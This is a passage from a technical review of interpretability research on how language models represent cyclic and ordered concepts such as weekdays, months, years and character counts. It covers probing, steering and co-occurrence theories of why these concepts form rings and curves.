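An analysis can miss a circle by testing the numbers in the wrong order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that networks trained on modular multiplication seem to use nearly all frequencies when researchers apply the transform suited to addition. The neurons form clean groups when researchers instead replace each number with its exponent as a power of a fixed base. For p = 7 and base 3, the order around the circle is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, which are the successive powers of 3 mod 7. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5, and the fifth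 power of 3 is 5 mod 7.

Nobody has a comparable transform for an arbitrary concept in a language model. A model's activations carry many concepts at once, so researchers must first find the subspace that holds the concept. They have done this for some familiar concepts, where they knew which quantity to look for. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that language models apply a version of the clock to numbers arranged on helices. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes circular number features that Llama 3.1 8B uses to add months.

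Researchers also can't list every possible input to a language model. They can list all 49 pairs of weekdays, but each pair can occur in an unlimited number of sentences, and the surrounding words change the activations too. In the small networks, only a and b vary, so the 3,481 points cover the whole shape evenly. A sample of prompts may leave gaps in a language model's ring or torus, or add variation unrelated to the concept.

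## The weekday circle in language models

The ring of weekdays is the most closely studied curved concept in language models. Researchers found it in 2024 while searching for features that need more than one dimension, and they changed models' answers by moving activations around it. However, one 2026 study shows that Llama 3.1 8B adds days by ordinary decimal addition, and another finds little meaning in the parts of the ring between the days.

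### Measuring whether a feature splits

Engels and colleagues wanted to find such features without choosing a concept first. Real activations rarely fit their definition of an irreducible feature exactly, so the researchers scored how close a two-dimensional cloud of points f comes to splitting into parts that are either independent or never active together.

For independent parts, they rotate the cloud, call its two coordinates a and b, and look for the rotation at which the coordinates have the least to do with each other. The result is the separability index:

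S(f) = min I(a; b)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate gives about the other. For seven evenly spaced weekdays without noise, S is 1.95 bits, so even at the best rotation one coordinate gives most of the 2.81 bits needed to name the day. For the four corners of a square, S is zero, because the coordinates are independent once the sides line up with the axes. The index therefore excludes the square formed by two yes-or-no properties, even though that square has a loop bar in persistent homology.

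For parts that take turns, they compute the mixture index, the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band:

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

The maximum is taken over v and c, which set the band's direction and position, while ε sets its width (0.1 in the paper's tests). If most points fit in one band, the feature is usually inactive in the direction across it, so the cloud is probably two features that rarely occur together. At most two of seven evenly spaced weekdays fit in such a band, which gives M = 0.29. A continuous ring has M ≈ 0.22, so the index barely distinguishes it from seven points.

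### Finding circles in an SAE

The search relied on how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) represent a ring. A dictionary with only two directions for the ring would need both for almost every point, which the training penalty discourages. A larger dictionary learns many directions spread around the ring and uses a few at a time. Neighbouring directions point nearly the same way, so the directions for one ring should form a cluster. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten directions on an artificial circle, the directions did spread out around it.

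Engels et al. (2024) sorted about 25,000 sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions from layer 7 of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations using only its directions and plotted the leading principal components. In the roughly 500 clusters they inspected, they found three circles: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century, each in order.

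The researchers then used the two indices as a check. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 by S × (1 − M), averaged over several planes. When the researchers combined the indices another way, the months ranked 105th. The scores would have shortened the search considerably, but the researchers still had to recognize the circles by eye.

In Mistral 7B, an open model, the researchers used a simpler method to cluster the directions of a larger SAE. It linked directions whose cosine similarity was at least 0.5 (at most 60° apart). Seven directions evenly spaced around a circle are each 51.4° from the next, so they would link up. The researchers inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters and found the days and months again, but no other feature that was clearly irreducible.

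This search did not use persistent homology, and a barcode might have missed the circles. In each GPT-2 cluster, the first principal component measured intensity and the circle's radius grew with it, so Engels and colleagues compare the shape to a cone. The circles became obvious only in a plot that left out the intensity component. Head-direction activity in non-REM sleep also formed a cone, and its loop bar disappeared although the angle was still present.

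### Moving a day around the circle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues had them complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Each weekday prompt combined one of the seven days with a number from one to seven, and each month prompt combined one of the 12 months with a number from one to 12.

| Model | Weekday prompts correct, of 49 | Month prompts correct, of 144 |
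|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing at random | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 did no better than guessing, although it has both circles. A model can therefore arrange the days in a ring without being able to do arithmetic with them. Word statistics alone can produce such rings (see the next section).

For the two larger models, the researchers trained a circular probe on the activation at the day's name. The probe keeps the top five principal components and finds the linear map that brings the activations closest to their days' positions on an ideal weekday circle. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the model relies on the circle, it should answer "two days from Monday" as if the prompt had named the new day instead of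 Monday.

The measure of the effect is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so a negative number means the new answer is more likely. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average over the weekday tests was −2.58, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 for the new answer. In early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation, and usually better than replacing the top five components. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

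The plane from the SAE cluster worked nearly as well, with an average of −2.01 at layer 8, and it transferred better to layer 6. When the researchers applied the layer-8 probes there, the ordinary probe had no effect (0.03), while the probe from the SAE plane gave −2.32. This is good evidence that the unlabelled search found a plane the model uses, not just one in which seven groups happen to form a circle.

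The researchers also tested a grid of positions inside and outside the circle at layer 5 of Mistral. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, so each day occupied a wedge of the plane.

These interventions show that the plane carries enough information to set the day, but not that the model calculates by rotating around the circle. Seven points in any other arrangement could pass the same test if later layers could distinguish them. Mistral's mistakes also fit poorly with rotation. Seven days is a full turn, which should be the easiest case, yet Mistral got all seven of those prompts wrong and completed "seven days from Monday" with Sunday. Of its 18 errors on weekdays, 13 were exactly one day too early.

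### Adding in base ten

Engels and colleagues also looked for the answer at the last token of the prompt. They subtracted the parts of Mistral's layer-25 activations that depended on the starting day alone or on the number of days alone, and the remainder formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. They suggested that the model might compute the answer with a clock or pizza algorithm, as small networks trained on modular addition do.

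In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B and found a different method. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

To locate the calculation, they trained a method to find small subspaces of the activation whose contents could be copied from one prompt into another to change the answer as if a single variable had changed. Eight dimensions were enough for weekdays. Just before the multilayer perceptron in layer 18, at the last token, they could change either the starting day or the number of days with over 98% accuracy. Just after it, they could change the answer with 98% accuracy. The model therefore combines the two inputs in that perceptron. Yet circular probes found no reliable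 weekday circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

They confirmed the decimal sum by moving it between tasks. When they copied the answer subspace from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 or 114. Across all the month questions, the intervention produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time and never produced a month. Copying from questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both questions is March. A circle with a period of 12 would have put those two sums at the same point. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a month question, made the model answer February.

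The sums lie on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For instance, 4 and 14 have the same position on the circle of period 10, but different positions on the circle of period 20. No circle has a period of 7 or 12, whereas the small networks in the previous section learned circles that matched their modulus exactly.

About 0.2% of that perceptron's neurons, 28 in total, do most of the adding. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on weekday questions with offsets of one to seven days fell from 92% to 41%. When they instead switched off all the other neurons, accuracy fell only to 90%. For plain addition, accuracy was 95% normally, 24% without the 28 neurons and 86% with only them.

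The model's errors support this account more strongly for months than for weekdays. On a circle, "four months after November" is no harder than "four months after January", but a model that adds first needs an extra step to wrap around when the sum passes 12. With offsets of up to a year, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered all 66 month questions that didn't wrap around, but only about 52 of the 78 that did. With offsets of up to a week, it correctly answered 20 of the 21 weekday questions that didn't wrap around and 25 of the 28 that did, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

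The account is least clear for weekdays, because the week has no agreed first day, whereas January is plainly month 1. The researchers had to count Monday as 5 to make sense of the numbers from weekday questions. In another experiment, they steered the model by rewriting the sum, and counting Saturday as 0 worked best. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, though they are confident that it uses the addition neurons. They tested only one model and only forward offsets, so backward offsets, such as "four months before July", may work differently.

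### How far the two results conflict

The measurements are compatible because they concern different places in the network. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the day's name, before the model had copied that day to the last token. Feucht and colleagues also found a circle there and did not dispute that it can carry the day's identity. The circle in Llama's late layers also resembles the one in Mistral's layer 25. In both models, the answer may form a circle only after the addition is done.

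In Llama 3.1 8B, the weekday circle appears to store the input and later the answer, while the addition takes place on other circles with decimal periods. This conflicts with Engels and colleagues' interpretation of the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Their suggestion that models use a clock or pizza algorithm for weekdays therefore looks wrong for Llama 3.1 8B. It may still be right for Mistral 7B, on which nobody has run the same tests, although Mistral's errors on full turns give some reason for doubt.

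It is also unclear whether the model gets the number it adds for a day from the circle or from another part of the activation. The intervention at the day's name cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it replaced the rest of the activation with an average, leaving the circle as the only source.

### Smooth steering near the output

There is a separate dispute about the arcs between the days. Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B smoothly at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They steered along a curve through the average activation for each correct answer, so they were following the late circle for the answer rather than the early circle for the day in the question.

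They compared this curve with the model's predictions by treating each prediction as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the seven days and of everything else. The average predictions for the seven answers also form a loop, because each gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours. Distances along the prediction loop correlated at 0.99 with distances along the activation curve and at 0.89 with straight-line distances between activations. Steering along the curve kept the predictions closer to the loop than steering along straight lines did, with an average departure of 0.34 compared with 0.93.

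They then used an optimizer to find activations that would move the predictions along the loop. The resulting paths stayed closer to the fitted curve than straight lines did (R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42). The curve therefore describes how activations near the output map to predictions and is a better guide for steering there than a straight line.

A point between two days may not have a meaning of its own. Halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, the model can give each day about half the probability, which is a mixture of two answers rather than a time between them. This close to the output, the model also has few layers left to turn a gradual change in the activation into an abrupt one.

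### Seven steps near the input

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted the same kind of curve but steered much earlier in the model. They used everyday sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", changed the activation at the day's name in layer 2, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. As they moved the activation around the ring at a constant rate, the output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. The response therefore had seven steps, which became sharper with each layer it passed through.

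On the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, steering the day's name at layer 2 again gave steps, while steering the last token at layer 28 gave a smooth response. This comparison changes both the token and the layer, but the choice of token follows from how the model works. Steering at the day's name produced the intended answer about 70% of the time through layer 14 and stopped working by layer 22. Steering at the last token did not work until layer 18 and reached 83% by layer 31. These layers closely match the point at which Llama adds the days.

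| Experiment | Token | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | Day's name | Early layers | Moving the activation around the circle changes the answer |
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Day's name | 2 | Steering around the ring changes the output in seven steps |
| Feucht and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Last token | 18 | The model forms a decimal sum, with no reliable weekday circle |
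| Feucht and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Last token | 22–25 | A circle for the answer appears |
| Wurgaft and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Last token | 28 | Steering along the curve changes the predictions smoothly |

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly. At each point on a grid covering the ring and its surroundings, they estimated how much a tiny change at layer 2 would alter the activation at the end of the sentence, counting changes in every direction. Earlier research had found that activations from ordinary text tend to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, and that sensitivity rises at the edges. Llama's sensitivity map had seven low points, one at each day. The low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

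The size of the contrast depends strongly on the direction of the change. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
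| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row is strong evidence that Llama and Mistral sort early activations into seven days, but its values would be high for any network that draws sharp boundaries between the days. The claim that the model rarely produces activations on the arcs depends more on the other rows, where the contrast is modest in Llama and Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

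The steps may come from the output vocabulary, which has a word for each of the seven days but none for the times between them. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the names of the days from the output, the effect shrank substantially but the seven peaks remained. They also acknowledge that researchers do not know what causes the plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks ordinary activations. The shape of the fitted curve could also matter, since a different curve through the same seven averages would pass through different points between them.

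The mouse's head-direction ring, by contrast, had no such preferred positions in REM sleep.

### Time of day

Engels and colleagues tried a version of Olah's "midnight on Tuesday" test at layer 30 of Mistral 7B, with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrases shifted towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next. They took this as evidence of continuity.

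Gupta and colleagues found a small shift of the same kind in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}". Explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring were evenly spaced and tracked time, 11 p.m. would be almost 24° from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far as the clock times did.

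The first principal component of these activations tracked the time of day, and the second and third contained the ring of weekdays. The leading time-of-day direction was at 88° to the plane of the ring, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane. So Llama represents "late on Tuesday" roughly as Tuesday plus a separate component for lateness, which is broadly consistent with the linear representation hypothesis.

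Steering confirmed that the model reads the time from the separate component. Gupta and colleagues used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and averaged the hour the model predicted next. If the ring represented time, moving the activation along it halfway to the next day should shift the prediction by many hours. The prediction shifted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change in the early-to-late direction, with the part along the ring removed, made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and the opposite change made it 1.8 hours earlier. This is the most convincing of their tests because it checks whether positions between days on the ring affect the predicted hour, as they should if the ring were a continuous scale of time.

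### Uncertainty between two days

The arcs might instead represent doubt about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the two days and how strongly the sentence favoured one of them. They read the layer 28 activation of Llama 3.1 8B at each sentence's final full stop.

In this test, the activation's distance from the centre of the ring reflected confidence, and its angle reflected the day. As the two days became equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre but stayed near the spoke of one of the days. For days two apart, its average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while its angular distance from the nearest spoke hardly changed (0.22 and 0.19 of the angle between adjacent days). When the sentence came to favour the other day, most activations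 lay on that day's spoke.

The averages alone would have been misleading, as they can be for any ring drawn from averages. If half the activations lie near Monday's spoke and half near Tuesday's, their mean falls on the arc between them, even if few individual activations do. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing the two groups separately.

Neighbouring days are the fairest test, because an angle is a poor way to express doubt between days further apart. For example, the point halfway between Monday and Wednesday is Tuesday, which the sentence never mentions. When the researchers repeated the test with five other kinds of wording, the activations formed two distinct groups for days two or three apart, but for neighbouring days the groups were too close to separate cleanly. The evidence against the arcs is therefore weakest for neighbouring days, where the arcs would have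 been most useful.

### Natural text

The templates might have missed the kinds of sentence that fill the arcs, so Gupta and colleagues also searched 574,217 ordinary web documents. They collected 49,678 excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending with the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and analyzed the remaining 32,799, again at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B.

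At first the arcs between days appeared occupied. Activations for the same day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the groups overlapped heavily. The preceding words might cause this scatter by moving an activation around the ring, as a continuous scale would require, or by shifting all seven days in the same direction.

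To separate the two, the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. This gave seven activations with identical preceding text, and subtracting their mean removed any shift they shared. It would not have removed a rotation around the ring, because rotating all seven points about their centre does not change their mean. After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven clusters with very little between them. The context therefore mostly shifts the whole ring without rotating it. This affects monitors that use a fixed threshold, as a later section explains.

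Scatter of 0.65 radii would also affect persistent homology. It would put many points inside the hole, so a barcode of the raw activations might show no clear loop. After the subtraction, the barcode should look more like that of seven separate clusters. Nobody has published that comparison. The subtraction also requires the other six versions of each sentence, which a researcher would not normally have outside an experiment.

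The ring also appears mostly at the day's name. At the tokens that follow, its radius is about a tenth as large, and in most layers a classifier can barely recover the day. A search that samples activations from the ends of sentences could miss the ring.

### Words between the days

All the excerpts end with the name of a day, so they cannot show whether other words lie on the arcs between days. Engels and colleagues had already found other words on the arcs of circles from Mistral's SAE, where the activations for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and those for "winter" lay between December and January.

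Words like "weekend" suggest that a position between two days on the ring can have a sensible meaning, although the model doesn't seem to use such positions to represent the time of day or uncertainty between two days. These words don't show that the ring is continuous, since "weekend" could be an eighth separate point. A stronger test would collect words and phrases that refer to a span of days without naming any day, and check whether moving an activation into the corresponding arc makes the model behave as though it had read them.

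Gupta and colleagues question whether the curve between the seven points represents anything, but not the circular arrangement itself. They also note that weekdays take only seven distinct values, so the weekday ring is more likely to look discrete than the ring for a continuous concept such as colour, which they leave for future work.

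## Why word statistics arrange concepts in circles

GPT-2 arranges the days and months in rings, most likely because of patterns in the text it learned from. Months that are close in the calendar appear together in writing more often than distant ones, and a model that only learns which words appear together will place the months in a ring. Calendar arithmetic probably didn't produce the rings, because GPT-2 cannot do it.

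### A table of weekdays

Suppose we count how often each pair of weekdays appears close together in a large body of text, correct for how common each day is, and find that the resulting score depends only on how many days apart the two are. In an invented example, the score is 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
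|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tue | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Wed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Thu | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fri | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sat | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Sun | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Such a table is called circulant. Its eigenvectors are the lists of seven numbers, one per day, that keep their proportions when multiplied by the table. The factor by which the table scales each list is that list's eigenvalue.

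Every circulant table has waves as eigenvectors. To see this, write α for 2π/7, give each day its angle a on the ideal weekday ring, and list the seven values of cos a. Multiplying by the table adds up, for each day, the cosines of the days at distance d on either side, and

cos(a + dα) + cos(a − dα) = 2 cos(dα) · cos a.

Every term is a multiple of cos a, and the multiple is the same for all seven days. The list of cosines is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

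1 + 2(0.6 cos α + 0.3 cos 2α + 0.1 cos 3α) ≈ 1.43.

The list of sines is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. A list of seven ones has a larger eigenvalue, 3, but it gives every day the same value, so it disappears once we subtract the average. The other four eigenvectors are waves that complete two or three cycles in a week, with eigenvalues of 0.32 and 0.25.

Using the cosine list for x-coordinates and the sine list for y-coordinates puts Monday at (1.00, 0.00), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43), Friday at (−0.90, −0.43), Saturday at (−0.22, −0.97) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). These are the corners of a regular heptagon in calendar order, although the table contains only scores for pairs of words.

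Calendar order requires a circulant table whose scores fall as the days get farther apart. If we swap 0.6 and 0.1, so that days three apart appear together most often, the leading waves complete two cycles per week. The ring then runs Monday, Friday, Tuesday and so on, like the frequency-2 circle in modular addition.

### From the table to word vectors

Word embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word from nothing but which words appear near one another. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from an earlier result that this training approximately fits the table

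M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear near each other and P(i) is the probability of word i alone. An entry is zero if two words meet as often as chance predicts, and positive if they meet more often. Training looks for vectors whose inner products match the entries. The best solution uses the table's leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the invented weekdays, this gives a heptagon of radius 0.64 that holds 72% of the variance between days, and the faster waves hold the rest.

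The main assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that two words' co-occurrence score (how far their co-occurrence departs from chance) depends only on the distance between them along the concept. Karkada and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, evenly spaced words on any cyclic concept have coordinates in cosine and sine pairs. They also found that the scores for months and for years fall roughly exponentially with distance. With exponential decay, slower waves always have larger amplitudes, so the ring dominates a plot of the top two components. The next wave bends the ring out of its plane, which is why months form a saddle in three dimensions.

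An ordered concept that does not wrap around, such as historical years, forms an open curve instead. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyzed votes in the US House of Representatives and showed that a hidden ordering produces this kind of curve, a horseshoe, when the data reliably record only which items are close. A plain ordered scale should therefore form a horseshoe.

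A linear probe can read a year from a curved arrangement because a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's error shrinks as it uses more components.

### Tests on trained models

Karkada and colleagues computed word vectors from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The months formed the predicted ring, the 365 calendar dates formed a closed curve, and the years formed an open curve. Activations for months and years in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, had similar shapes. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components varied slowly across the map, as expected if co-occurrence depends on geographic distance. The theory predicted the frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes well, but usually not their overall scale. The tests did not include weekdays, so the statistical explanation of the weekday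 ring is inferred by analogy with the months.

Some words broke the symmetry. The years of the two world wars put kinks in the curve because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. "May" sat apart from the other months in the word vectors because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it stayed out of place at every layer when the prompt was just the word itself, but moved towards the ring over successive layers when the prompt began "The month of the year is". Pairwise word counts cannot explain that movement, so something else in the model must produce it.

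Karkada and colleagues set the score for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and recomputed the vectors with 1,000 coordinates. Surprisingly, the months still formed a ring in the right order. Other words had supplied the information. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the ring, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

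A seasonal pattern shared by N words produces eigenvalues that grow in proportion to N, whereas deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries. The ring therefore depends on a large part of the vocabulary, not just the month names. Fewer words are obviously tied to particular weekdays than to particular months, though "church" and "weekend" might be.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the month analysis on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average score at each distance explained 87% of the variation between individual pairs of months. The average cosine similarity between the predicted positions and the word vectors was 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

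The theory also extends to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, two chords appear together nearly as often when both move up or down in pitch together, or when both are inverted. For these chords, the theory predicts two interleaved rings, one of major and one of minor chords, and the chord vectors matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and constellations, it predicts a sphere plus faster waves over its surface, and five of seven language models had these in the predicted order.

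Storan and colleagues caution that many families of words have no such symmetry. Their theorems also cover only word embeddings, so they don't guarantee the same result for a language model's activations, although applying them there has worked in the cases tried.

### Rings from compression

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, obtained the month ring with a different method. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Because the compressed version has fewer coordinates than there are words, the vectors for different words must overlap, so the presence of one word affects the reconstruction of others.

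Prieto and colleagues show that this interference helps when words are correlated, though researchers had mostly treated it as noise for the network to suppress. If the vector for "December" points partly in the same direction as the vector for "Christmas", the presence of "December" in a passage raises the network's estimate for "Christmas", which is usually right. When all twelve months appear in a passage, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. The arrangement also needs smaller weights than giving each word its own direction, so a training penalty on large weights encourages it.

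The months formed a ring in the raw word lists, after PCA, and again in the vectors of an autoencoder with 1,000 coordinates. In the Wikipedia autoencoders, the ring disappeared as the number of coordinates grew, while the first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer. The number of coordinates also mattered in a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations were cyclic. Networks with fewer than six coordinates kept the circle, those with six to ten arranged the features in opposite pairs, and those with 12 gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

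The two theories differ on whether the ring survives as dimensions are added. Karkada and colleagues' word vectors keep the ring however many dimensions they have, because they are trained to match the co-occurrence table. An autoencoder has to reproduce individual words, and with enough dimensions it does that best by giving each word its own direction. Language models fit neither theory exactly, since they predict words from context and have to store far more than a vocabulary.

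### Distance along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what distances between activations mean. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them, such as hues around a colour wheel. They assume that each value corresponds to one direction in activation space, and that nearby values have nearby directions. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between activations is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values.

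Suppose the activations have length 1, and two of them represent values a distance d apart, with cosine similarity g(d²). The distance between these activations is √(2 − 2g(d²)), which for small d is close to √(−2g′(0)) · d, a fixed multiple of d. Adding up small steps shows that lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths within the concept, even if straight-line distances are not.

Linking each point to its nearest neighbours gives an estimate of lengths along the curve. For calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these lengths correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Colours in the same model followed the order of the colour wheel, but the estimated lengths matched distances on the wheel less closely.

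GPT-2's representations of the years of the 20th century were in almost perfect order, but equal spacing did not fit them. Modell and colleagues got a correlation of 0.99 only when they measured years by log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, a year in the late 1990s takes up almost six times as much of the curve as one in the early 1900s. They chose this scale after equal spacing had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than if they had predicted the scale in advance.

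Co-occurrence statistics can explain why similarity falls with distance, but the two accounts are inconsistent at short range. If similarity falls exactly exponentially with distance d, the *squared* gap between nearby activations is proportional to d, so the measured length of the curve grows without limit as it is measured in shorter steps. Keeping only the lowest-frequency waves removes the problem. That may be why Modell and colleagues usually had to reduce the data to a few dimensions before the distances matched.

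### What the theory implies for detection

The theory predicts that cyclic concepts should form rings, ordered ones open curves, and places on a map curved sheets, provided that enough words vary with the concept. Before examining a model, researchers can check whether word co-occurrence in text reflects the concept's structure. In Storan and colleagues' Wikipedia sample, how often two stars appeared together had almost no correlation (0.01) with how close they are in the sky. In four stargazing guides with only 131,000 words, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.45, although the researchers had picked those guides from 24 astronomy books because they passed this test. If text doesn't order a concept consistently, the theory gives no reason to expect a curve.

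If the theory is right, ordinary text produces the ring in almost any model, so finding one is weak evidence that the model uses it. Word vectors, for example, contain the month ring even though they perform no calculations.

Even when embeddings have a periodic pattern, a linear probe may not be able to read it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that number embeddings repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and so do the raw frequencies of numbers in text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, on the same data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for a number's last digit scored 85 on the transformer but stayed at chance on the LSTM, although the LSTM had the stronger period-10 pattern. In the LSTM, the averages for the ten digits were well separated, but individual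 numbers were scattered so widely that the groups overlapped, which a plot of the averages would not show.

Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing inherited rings from those a task creates by checking whether the arrangement follows correlations in the data. In modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once, so there are no correlations to inherit. The model uses its circles to calculate the answer, since accuracy was 94% when the researchers kept only the circular coordinates and 3% when they removed them. The month ring follows correlations in text, and the weekday ring probably does too.

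A model can still use a ring that comes from word statistics. Moving a day's representation around the ring changed Mistral's answers, while Feucht and colleagues found that Llama does the addition itself in base ten. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) steered Llama 2 7B along a curve of release dates for songs, films and books, which changed the years the model gave.

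### Rings that a circuit produces

The ring attractor theory of head-direction cells relies on the same mathematics, but there the table describes connections between cells. In the model that *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) analyzes, the strength of the connection between cells j and k is

W(j, k) = J₁ + J₂ cos(θⱼ − θₖ),

where θ is a cell's preferred heading, J₁ sets the inhibition that all cells share and J₂ the extra excitation between cells with similar headings. With evenly spaced headings, this table is circulant too, and apart from the constant its only eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues are one cosine and one sine.

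In a ring attractor, a circulant table of connections sustains the bump of activity, while a circulant table of word counts only determines where training places the words. Preferred positions do not distinguish the two, because a ring attractor can have them too. In the N-cell ring attractor in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), activity can rest stably at only N points, with an unstable point between each neighboring pair.

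Karkada and colleagues suggest that statistics may also shape grid cells, since a network that learns to predict an animal's next position from its past paths should develop similar waves. But the tori were present in rat pups that had not yet begun to explore, which is evidence against the tori originating this way.

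## Curves for numbers and character counts

With only seven weekdays, it is hard to tell a continuous ring from seven separate labels. Counts and numbers have many more values for a curve to pass through. Researchers have closely studied two examples, the number of characters in a line of text (up to 150) and the whole numbers from 0 to 99.

### Counting characters in a line

Many emails, source files and court rulings have lines of fixed width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict where each line ends, although its tokens don't indicate how many characters they contain. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their prompts, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word takes up ten characters, so Haiku predicts a line break.

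The researchers took varied prose and replaced its line breaks with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged Haiku's layer 2 activations for each character count. The 150 averages form the six-dimensional curve described earlier, which resembles a helix in the first three principal components and has a more complicated twist in the next three. Single activations are less precise than the averages. A classifier trained to predict the character count after layer 1 had a root-mean-square error of five characters.

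### Why the curve ripples

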